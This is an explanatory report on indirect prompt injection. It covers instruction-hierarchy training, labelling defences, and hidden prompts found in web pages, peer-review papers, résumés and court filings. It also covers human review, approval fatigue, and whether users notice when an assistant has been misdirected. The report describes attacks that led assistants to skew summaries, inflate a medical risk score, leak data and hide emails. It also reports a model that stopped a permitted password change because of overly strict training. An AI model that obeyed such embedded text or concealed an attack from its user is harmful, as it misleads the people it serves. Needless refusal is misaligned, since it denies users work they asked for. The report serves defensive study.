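Role labels such as *system*, *user* and *tool* also mark text, and models learn in training to rank them. Wallace and colleagues introduced this ranking in 2024 and called it the *instruction hierarchy*.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how they trained an OpenAI model to follow the ranking, and state the rule in mathematical form. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let *C*ᵢ be the answers that the instructions from role *i* allow, starting with the highest role. At each step:

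- If some answers are in both *B*ᵢ₋₁ and *C*ᵢ, the model keeps only those, and they become *B*ᵢ.
- If no answer is in both, the model ignores the instruction, and *B*ᵢ is the same as *B*ᵢ₋₁.

Suppose a user asks for a summary in English and the web page contains an instruction to write in German. No answer can satisfy both, so the model ignores the page's instruction. But a summary can be in English and also name program B first. Read literally, the rule would let the white line determine the order of the programs, because it doesn't conflict with the user's request.

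*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same principle to a five-level ranking, with data and tool outputs at the bottom. If two instructions are compatible, the model should follow both. Ye and colleagues give a stricter reading, in which a model should use the content of tool outputs but never obey it, which would rule out obeying the white line.

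To train GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues created simple tasks that paired an instruction from a higher role, such as never to output a certain word, with a conflicting message from a lower role. A second model wrote the conflicting messages, testing them on the model in training and revising them based on which ones worked. A short program then checked each answer, and the training rewarded answers that obeyed the higher role.

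A model could score well on such tasks by refusing everything that looks risky, so the team added harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these tasks, the trained model refused many more legitimate requests.

The training raised the model's average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of embedded instructions, which used a fixed set of attacks, the share resisted rose from 44% to 100%. The team also paid 127 people to attack the models on the training tasks, with a bounty for success. These attackers could keep revising their attempts, and they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The training made some other results slightly worse. For example, graders preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from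 71%.

Newer models follow the ranking better than older ones. On *IH-Benchmark* (2026), most scores for GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models were above 90 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored as low as 59. However, much of this research concerns conflicts between a developer and a user rather than between a user and a web page. The training set in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), for instance, consists of pairs of conflicting system and user instructions.

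Developers can also enforce the ranking while a model is running. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, identified the attention heads in which lower-ranking text had more influence than higher-ranking text. They strengthened the stored values for the higher-ranking text and weakened those for the conflicting text. In tests with conflicting roles, this raised the share of answers that followed the higher-ranking role from under 18% to as much as 92%. The method needs no training, but it requires access to the model's internals and a way to tell which passages conflict.

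### The structure a page already has

A web page's code can act as a label without anyone adding one. The HTML can show a model that a passage is in a comment, a visitor's post or an element with white text. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues.

Khodayari and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took 100 different embedded instructions from their web count, each on its original page, and gave the pages to 13 models in four formats, making 5,200 runs. The task was always to summarise the page, and the researchers checked every answer by hand.

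| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Run failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most vulnerable. They followed the instruction in 8.0% of runs on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models.

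The low figures for HTML and full responses are partly misleading, because these formats are long and many runs failed when the page didn't fit into the model's input. Even without the failed runs, though, the rates are only about 1.4% and 0.3%. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because few of its runs failed. It describes the page as a browser displays it, including which parts are headings, links or buttons. But it may omit some hidden text, so in some runs the instruction may never have reached the model.

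The researchers conclude that models use the structure to recognise that an instruction is out of place. On the accounting page, the HTML might show that the hidden line is white, which plain text would not. But if the colour is set in a separate styling file, a model that receives only the HTML can't tell that the line is white.

Developers convert pages to plain text because it is shorter and costs less to process. A structured snapshot is one compromise. An extractor could also mark or omit hidden passages, which would deal with the white line but not with a visible instruction.

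### Notices from publishers

Some labels come from the publishers of web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found 7,887 embedded instructions in nine types of custom HTTP header. The most common were X-AI, with 6,535 instances, and X-LLM, with 1,022. Others had names such as X-AI-License or addressed a particular product, such as ChatGPT. Some pages had similar notices in their metadata, under names such as "ai-directive".

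Many of these requests are reasonable. About half of the instructions meant to protect data concerned personal information, and these were spread over 1,501 hosts. Most of the others concerned copyright. A site owner who doesn't want an AI company to reuse people's biographies has a legitimate interest in saying so.

Such a notice has the same form as an attack. It addresses an AI system, visitors usually can't see it, and it often begins with an order to disregard earlier instructions. A model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved content will therefore ignore the request about biographies too, while a model that follows publishers' notices might also obey the one on the accounting page. Many of the embedded instructions in the count state no clear rule about access, because they are only meant to disrupt the program that reads them.

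The older way for a site to address automated visitors is *robots.txt*, a file that lists which programs may fetch which parts of the site, following the published standard RFC 9309. The program that fetches pages can read this file with ordinary software before it downloads any pages, so the site's request never has to pass through a language model. That software would ignore a line about program B, because the line isn't a rule it recognises.

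But robots.txt is only a request, and Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents don't consistently respect it. It also covers only which pages a program may fetch, while many publishers want to say how an AI system may use the text afterwards. The researchers ask whether the web needs a more expressive standard that software can read and enforce. Such a standard might give publishers less reason to phrase their requests as attacks.

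### Origin is not honesty

A label can show that a sentence came from a web page, but not whether the sentence is true. The false claim about the auditor would have the same label as the genuine prices, so a model that followed every rule about labels could still repeat it. A label also wouldn't help with the emailed refund approval that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian discuss, because true and invented approvals would be labelled the same way.

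Role labels are also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix the roles during training, so models learn fewer than five levels of trust. An email from the user's manager and a page by an unknown seller may both arrive as tool output, although the user would trust them very differently.

Retrieved content can imitate a more trusted source, and a model may treat it as that source despite its untrusted label. Ye and colleagues found that attack success rose from 2% to 70% as models' internal activity showed more confusion about the source of the text.

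In the experiment with 13 models, commercial models such as GPT pointed out the embedded instruction in 25.1% of runs and small models in 4.8%. As in the BrowseSafe++ tests, recognising the instruction did not always stop a model from following it. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

A strict rule never to act on labelled text prevents the assistant from completing tasks in which the user wants it to act on that text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that the same email can be data in one context and an instruction in another.

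Dhouib and colleagues found that training against embedded instructions can teach models an overly strict rule. In one test, a user asked an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and completed the change. A model trained to resist embedded instructions stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training penalised following bad directions in tool outputs but gave it little reason to follow good ones.

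The RAISED training method is meant to avoid this. A model first solves tasks that require it to act on legitimate guidance from tools, and the software records the model's probabilities for each next token. A copy of the model then learns to produce the same probabilities, both on the original tool outputs and on versions with an embedded instruction. In AgentDojo's simulated tasks, this training cut the success rate of attacks on one open model from 39.5% to 1.0%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by one percentage point, compared with seven for an earlier method that gave similar protection. The attacks were fixed, so the test doesn't show how the model would do against an adaptive attacker.

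### The case for using labels anyway

Defenders of labelling reply that it adds little overhead and can be combined with other safeguards. Spotlighting requires no training or second model. Shi and colleagues estimate that spotlighting roughly doubles the number of tokens in the marked text, which added 100 to 200 tokens to a typical request in their data. A long web page would add more.

Labels and instructions can also add to the protection that training provides. Shi and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist embedded instructions, and it succeeded in 94.6% of cases. Adding a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information cut the rate to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% on the older Gemini 2.0, which lacked this training. However, the warning covered only private data, and an assistant could not always obey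 it if users wanted it to share such data.

Adding more measures doesn't always help. Guo and colleagues tried repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the untrusted text, and adding an explanation of the ranking to the system message. Some measures like these made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of capability. On the trained model, the gains were small and the loss of capability was larger, and some measures made it less robust. But a second check on the model's answers cut the success rate of people who kept revising their attacks from 11.7% to 7.1%.

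In July 2025, Microsoft described spotlighting as a *probabilistic* defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail. Microsoft combines it with a detector and with fixed limits on what an assistant can do. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. The company assumes that some embedded instructions will get through, and tries to design its products so that these can't lead to stolen data or unwanted actions. The fixed limits would not stop a summary of the accounting page from naming program B first, because the user asked for the summary.

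## How do people inspect documents for embedded instructions?

Manual inspection usually starts with something that looks suspicious, such as a phrase that a program has matched or an odd gap on a page. The reviewer then has to decide whether the text is meant for a machine or only looks that way. The fullest published example is the check behind Khodayari and colleagues' web count, which confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 phrase matches.

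### How reviewers checked the web count

Software had already grouped duplicate matches. Two reviewers at Khodayari and colleagues divided the material between them and followed six steps:

1. They accepted every match in an HTTP header as a real instruction without reviewing it individually, because standard headers are very unlikely to contain such phrases.
2. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches look like. Typical ones were tutorials, documentation and code examples.
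3. They gave the same label to other matches that had the same surrounding HTML tags, web address parameters and page topic as a group in the sample.
4. They sorted the remaining matches by website and topic, and opened representative pages in a browser.
5. They gave priority to text that the page's styling concealed or that addressed language models directly, and checked both how it looked and what it was doing there.
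6. They read every match that was still undecided and asked whether it functioned as an instruction to an AI system or merely discussed one.

The reviewers cross-checked a random 200 entries from each reviewer's share to see whether they were applying the same standard. They discussed any disagreements and judged the unclear cases together.

About half of all the matches were false. The 7,887 header matches were accepted automatically, and reviewers confirmed 7,500 of the other 23,319, or about a third. About half of the final count therefore depends on the assumption that the header matches were real. That assumption is reasonable, because people don't publish tutorials in HTTP headers. The third step is riskier, because a wrong label in the sample would be applied to every page with the same structure.

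### Steps for a single document

A reviewer with one document can follow a shorter version of this procedure without special software.

1. *Extract the plain text.* Copy everything on the page or in the file and paste it into a plain-text editor, which discards colour and size.
2. *Compare it with the displayed page.* Look for words that appear only in the editor. Unexplained white space in the document is a good place to start.
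3. *Look at comments and metadata.* Copying the text misses these, so open the page's source code or the file's properties.
4. *Read the surrounding context.* The passage may only be an example in an article about prompt injection.
5. *Decide whom the passage addresses.* It may be written for a human reader, for any AI system or for a particular product. Check also whether the user's task calls for following it.
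6. *Record the reason.* Note the exact text, its location, how the author hid it and why it counts as an embedded instruction, so that a second person can check the decision.

Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* gives an example of the first two steps. The site's staff copied the heading and first paragraph of a court filing into a word processor, then deleted every word they could see in the original, which left only the hidden text.

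The text pasted from the accounting page would include one line that isn't visible on the screen. The line is a request for AI assistants to put program B first, so the reviewer would record it as an embedded instruction in white text. The reviewer wouldn't flag the false claim about the auditor at any step, because it is visible and written for the reader.

### Peer review

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers give the paper to a language model and submit the review it writes. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors had begun hiding instructions for these models in preprints, which are papers posted online before publication.

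Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases typical of hidden prompts and found 18 manuscripts that contained them. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance and two asked for both. The other three supplied an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. All 18 were on arXiv, a preprint server that many computer scientists use, and the same searches of four other servers found nothing. Lin thinks 18 is an undercount, because authors could hide a prompt in the version they submit for review and remove it before they post the paper publicly.

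Some authors defended the prompts as *honeypots*, traps for reviewers who use AI against the rules. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes an author who began hiding prompts after a rejection that seemed to rest on an AI-written review. Lin replies that a real honeypot would not benefit the author. It might, for example, ask for a review of a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the submission's chances. The prompts in all 18 manuscripts asked for praise. Lin adds that many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, some perhaps without much thought.

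The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ruled that month, in its *Publication Ethics* statement, that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to use language models. The statement compares it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers may not accept bribes. ICML accepts hidden prompts that only detect AI use. The organisers had found a handful of manipulative prompts in papers they had already accepted. They reported the authors to the conference's board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was only about a week away.

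Both kinds of prompt work only if the reviewer's model follows them. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 experiments on conference papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%, and instructions near the start of the paper had the most influence. The paper notes that organisers can use the same weakness to mark and detect AI-written reviews. In Lin's tests, the hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

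ICML used such probes in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe the method:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review.
3. They looked for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models.
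4. A person read every flagged review to make sure that the reviewer wasn't simply reporting the hidden text.

Any particular pair of phrases has less than a one in ten billion chance of being drawn, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one wrong flag among all the reviews under the no-AI rule at 0.0001. The final check is for texts that mention an instruction without following it, a problem Khodayari's reviewers also faced.

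The probes flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of the flagged reviewers were reviewing as a condition of submitting them. The number of undetected cases is unknown. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. However, a reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer, and the method was publicly known for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless users.

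Hidden probes also create work for careful reviewers. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, put them in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a reviewer, sometimes converted PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the prompts visible. Auer assumed the first paper's authors had inserted the prompt and initially rejected the paper, then withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four assigned papers and in the organisers' copy of Atito's own paper. Hidden text does not show who inserted it, so a reviewer should check other documents from the same source, or the author's original file, before accusing anyone.

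### Hiring

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their software flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, as containing hidden prompts. In the company's long-term data, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% before 2024, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

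Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The rule-based one searches the PDF for text that is tiny or barely visible, and a language model then judges whether each hidden passage is an attempt at manipulation. The image-based one gives a model pictures of the pages along with the extracted text and asks which text is missing from the pictures. They ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked a sample by hand. They confirmed a flag only if the text was in the file at the reported position, a person could hardly see it, and it appeared to be a deliberate attempt to influence the screening.

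| Flagged by | Résumés | Reviewed by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The rule-based detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text, scraps of watermarks, and unusual headers and footers. The image-based detector sometimes reported that visible text was hidden. Agreement between two methods was therefore much better evidence than a flag from only one.

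The reviewer found nothing in the 100 unflagged résumés in the table's last row, but that result is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 3% in the whole unflagged group, or some 1,800 résumés. That is more than twice the roughly 720 that the team's results imply among the flagged ones. A larger sample would have been slow to check, because no detector had marked a passage and the reviewer had to compare the full text of each résumé with its pages. Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, although it comes from the rule-based detector alone, and about 14% of that detector's flags were false.

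Over 90% of the hidden prompts contained only professional content, such as lists of skills that the applicant hoped a program would count, rather than instructions. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, when screening software mostly searched for keywords. By the team's percentages, only about 140 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained an instruction, or one in 1,400 of all the résumés examined.

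In extracted text, a hidden list of skills looks the same as a visible one, so neither software nor a person can recognise it from that text alone. In one test, Meta's Prompt Guard found five of the 100 confirmed cases among 10,000 résumés. Comparing the extracted text with the displayed page reveals the hidden list.

### Courts

Matthew Elliott was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer. On July 24, 2026, he filed a motion that contained instructions in tiny white type. The instructions told any AI model that read the motion to agree with it and to help reverse a clerk's earlier decision.

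Judge Walter Spader was working through a case on paper when he noticed stretches of extra white space in two of Elliott's filings. He looked more closely and found embedded instructions, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). For *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026), Koebler downloaded the filings from the court's website and also found the instructions.

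On July 31, the court warned Elliott about concealed text and called a hearing for August 4. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing, though these were jokes, not instructions to an AI. At the hearing, Elliott described the original text as an audit of whether the court was using AI to read its filings. This resembles the honeypot defence in peer review, and Lin's reply also applies. An instruction to include a harmless code word would have tested for AI use, but the original text asked for a result in Elliott's favour.

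Spader did not believe the explanation. In the August 6 decision, quoted in Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, Spader treated the concealment itself as evidence of a malicious purpose, because Elliott could have addressed AI systems in visible text. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text did not affect any ruling. Spader held that the attempt was still wrong because the opposing lawyers, or anyone else, might have given the document to an AI tool. The court withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must file all future documents on paper, but the case can continue.

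Spader found no earlier American decision on the subject and cited one from Brazil. According to the OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026), a labour court there had fined two lawyers for hiding instructions meant for its AI system, Galileu. Unlike the Connecticut court, the Brazilian court used AI on its cases.

Brazilian courts have also published guidance for reviewers. In May 2026, CIJMG, a research centre of the state courts in Minas Gerais, issued *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé*. Besides invisible text, it lists other places to check, including file properties, image captions, bibliographies and the end of long documents. It suggests that a judge ask the party whether a filing contains a hidden prompt before imposing a fine for contempt, and it requires staff to read and validate everything an AI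 tool produces.

The guidance includes a prompt for judges to give their AI tools. If the tool finds an embedded instruction, it must report who filed the document, where the instruction is, its full text and whether the tool followed it. A human reviewer should keep nearly the same record. But the prompt also directs the tool to draft a penalty at the maximum level, so a false alarm would reach the judge as a finished finding of misconduct. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance's rule that AI must not decide the merits of a case.

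In CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), the courts of Acre, another state, adopted this guidance in July together with a security protocol from a federal court. Users paste the protocol into the tool at the start of a session. The tool must then warn the user about any sign of embedded instructions it detects and, in serious cases, withhold its draft until the user confirms. It must also ask the user when their request and the attached material seem to conflict.

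### What human reviewers miss

Reviewers cannot read every document. If comparing a résumé's text with its pages took five minutes, checking the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged would take one person about 5,100 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. In practice, people see only what software flags or what they notice by chance. Spader found the Connecticut text because it left a gap, which a careful author could have avoided.

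The screen that a reviewer uses may also leave out part of what the model receives. Chang and colleagues note that asking a person to approve a source helps only if the screen shows what the software passes to the model. An altered font can also make the words on a page differ from the words that software extracts, as in the tests in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). Lin recommends that journals use software to read the text from an image of each page and compare it with the text in the file. This can reveal such differences and ordinary hidden text, but it would not find an instruction that appears in both the image and the file.

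Many language models can read dozens of languages and several common encodings, so a model may understand a passage that its reviewer can see but not understand. Chang and colleagues note that this also depends on the reviewer, since a judge in Acre can easily read a Portuguese sentence that may mean nothing to a judge in Connecticut. A cautious reviewer can hold back any passage they can't read until someone has translated it, but this delays many harmless documents.

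Visible instructions can be the hardest to catch, because no gap, odd colour or strange code makes a reviewer look twice. Suppose the accounting page had no white line, but its visible text included the claim that any fair summary of the three programs should begin with B. A reviewer who compared the extracted text with the page would find no difference. The reviewer would have to decide solely on the basis of whom the sentence addresses, and a reader could easily take it for the page writer's own opinion of the programs.

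## Do users notice when an assistant has been misdirected?

Users usually don't notice when an assistant has been misdirected. In the largest experiment on the question, the attack succeeded nearly every time, but participants who had seen only a general warning at the start noticed something odd in about one task in twelve. Users often see only the assistant's answer, whereas a court or a recruiter can inspect the document itself. If the white line on the accounting page works, the user reads a fluent, normal-looking summary that names program B first.

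### The HAT-Lab experiment

For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, where 303 people each did three of nine realistic tasks with the help of an AI assistant. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and answering email. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about attacks.

In five tasks, the assistant read an embedded instruction in a job advertisement, a résumé, a medical questionnaire, a piece of code or a web page. In the medical task, hidden text in a depression questionnaire led the assistant to report a dangerously high risk score for a patient who was not severely depressed. The other four tasks used related methods, including an email containing an instruction to leak personal data and a tool description that made the assistant overstate a competitor's price.

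Each participant received one of three warnings. The first was a single notice at the start, the second was a small reminder beside every answer, and the third was an alert that appeared with a suspicious answer and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it. The researchers later asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

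| Warning | Noticed something odd | Group size in the methods section | Group size in the results table |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-time notice | 8.6% | 101 | 183 |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 103 | 60 |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 99 | 60 |

The two sets of group sizes don't match. Li and colleagues report an overall rate of 14.1%, which fits the second set, since groups of nearly equal size would have given about 18%. The rates also seem to count tasks rather than people, because no whole number of people in a group of 101 or 183 comes to 8.6%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that 85 participants (28%) perceived an attack, which makes sense if that includes everyone who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. With 60 people in each of the smaller groups, the difference between the reminder and the alert could be chance, but the difference between the one-time notice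 and either of the others is harder to explain that way.

Noticing something odd is also easier than working out what happened. Li and colleagues state that only 2.7% of users correctly identified the attack, but they are inconsistent about which users they mean. In one place the figure covers all participants, and in another only those with the one-time notice, compared with 17.2% of those with the alert. The second is more plausible, because a rate of 17.2% in the alert group alone would have pushed the overall figure above 2.7%.

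These rates describe what happens after an attack has worked. The researchers designed the attacks to succeed almost every time, and in their checks 98.9% of them worked on GPT-4o, the assistant's model. Newer assistants resist many such attacks, so their users would see fewer misleading answers. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw answers unaffected by an attack, so it doesn't show how many people would have answered "unsure" without one.

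### Who noticed

Technical expertise did not help people notice more. Among people with the one-time notice, technical professionals noticed something in 6.8% of tasks (about 14 of 207) and other participants in 9.6% (about 33 of 342), a gap that chance could explain. In the two code tasks, the professionals noticed 0.0% and 9.1% of attacks, and the others noticed 8.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the result and assume that the assistant reached it properly.

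Before the tasks, about three quarters of the participants were confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's output, but they noticed no more than the rest. Some said that they had checked the first few items, found them correct and trusted the others. Others were too absorbed in the task to look for anything else. Only 24% of those who got the one-time notice remembered seeing it.

People who trusted the assistant's output less during a task noticed attacks more often, in 23% of cases compared with 7%. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that scepticism protects people, but noticing an error could also have lowered their trust. They also argue that people recognise a risky task without acting on it. Participants rated the medical manipulation as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, the paper's sample questionnaire reveals the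 manipulation before the severity question, so the ratings may reflect only hindsight.

Even careful checking can miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent's work on software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied widely from task to task, but their confidence stayed the same.

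### When the instruction is on the screen

People can miss an embedded instruction even when they read the page themselves, without an assistant. For *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made six manipulated versions of the page for each of 39 everyday web tasks, such as booking a flight, or 234 in all. In one version, a long pop-up privacy policy contained a harmful instruction in its fine print, along with an official-sounding reason to hand over sensitive information.

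Six AI agents attempted the tasks on all 234 pages, and 39 people did six tasks each. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the malicious policy, and 35 (89.7%) went on to enter information the task didn't need. The same attack succeeded against the agents in 18% to 74% of cases. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the comparison is more dated than the human results.

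The study doesn't directly measure how well people supervise an agent, because the participants did the tasks themselves. They also used invented personal details, so they had less to lose, although the researchers had told them to avoid privacy violations. Still, few people read privacy policies, and a supervisor who doesn't read the fine print can't tell when an agent is following instructions in it.

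For another of the six manipulations, a paid subscription switched on by default, the paper reports a human failure rate of 76.9% in a table but 35.9% in the text. People were nearly as vulnerable as most of the agents if the table is right, but much less vulnerable if the text is right, so the comparison between people and agents on that attack is unreliable.

Supervision can help in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's agent Operator on websites with manipulative designs. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental effort.

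### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, send a message or change a file. This lets the user stop an agent that has followed an embedded instruction, but only if the user recognises that the action is harmful.

A 2026 browser game tests whether players can spot a coding agent's dangerous commands by having them approve or deny each command against the clock. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made about 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 rounds, and the average player approved about a third of the dangerous commands. The page also gives a figure of 34%, but this is the share of all commands that were dangerous, not the miss rate.

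Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a computer, but 35.0% of commands that overstepped the task, for example by reading stored passwords. The command they missed most often ran a script with a harmless-sounding name, and 64.7% approved it. A log just above the request showed that the script would send data to an outside server, so most players either didn't read the log or didn't understand it.

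Players also blocked safe commands, including 45% of requests to delete old build files, a routine step in programming. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

The game's timer makes mistakes more likely than in real work, but the players also had two advantages. They knew they were looking for threats, and threats were far more common than in ordinary use. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) came closer to normal conditions. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, its coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

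Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The company's automated check, *auto mode*, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk. But the company's figures from ordinary use show a similar habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The decline over a session is better evidence, because the dangerous command was equally dangerous throughout.

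### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue* as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. OpenAI reports that users of its coding agent, Codex, commonly react to frequent approval requests by switching to a mode without restrictions, writing rules that allow far too much, or approving commands they don't fully understand.

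In the study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button simply to make requests go away, and three said they read requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do, and in some both were true.

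Companies can misread a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may instead come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. When an agent asks less often because its user always says yes, the user may have been approving out of fatigue rather than real consent.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. Even a user who reads that line carefully may be unable to tell what the command will do.

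### Answers that hide the attack

An attacker can also try to keep signs of the attack out of the assistant's answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which an AI judge scored the final answer in 34 of 41 scenarios. To succeed in those scenarios, an attack normally had to leave no sign of the embedded instruction or the harmful action in the answer.

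In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A message disguised as marketing leads the assistant to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user would have to open the inbox to find out what is missing.

In the competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. But an assistant that reads thousands of pages and emails gives attackers many chances, so a low success rate can still lead to harm.

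Hiding the attack was difficult. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer also passed the judge's checks 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other answers contained a clue or failed another requirement, so a very attentive reader might have caught some of those attacks. But the HAT-Lab results suggest that most users, unlike the judge, would not be looking for clues.

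These models were from 2025. Dziemian and colleagues later tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 2,679 of the attacks that had succeeded on at least one earlier model. Of these, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a test for Anthropic with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automated reviewer. The attacks were fixed and had been tuned against an older Claude model. Sonnet 5 did much worse on BrowseSafe++ pages, where attackers could revise their text after each failure.

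Tests that use familiar attacks may also understate the risk. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test on ten AgentDojo tasks in which the benchmark's own attack failed against every model. The models most often acted on instructions from another person in a record such as a payment or a calendar entry. A user who saw the result might take it for a reasonable response to a colleague or friend.

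### Does the assistant tell its user?

In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models tell the user when they recognise an embedded instruction. The models looked up a fact, such as a stock count or the status of a booking, on a simulated noticeboard. The noticeboard also contained a message to another AI system. In the harmful version, this message asked for something like a false count or a secret cancellation.

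In half of the sessions, the user's request included an extra sentence asking the model to mention any messages addressed to other AI agents. The table gives the results for harmful messages in plain text, with 32 sessions in each cell.

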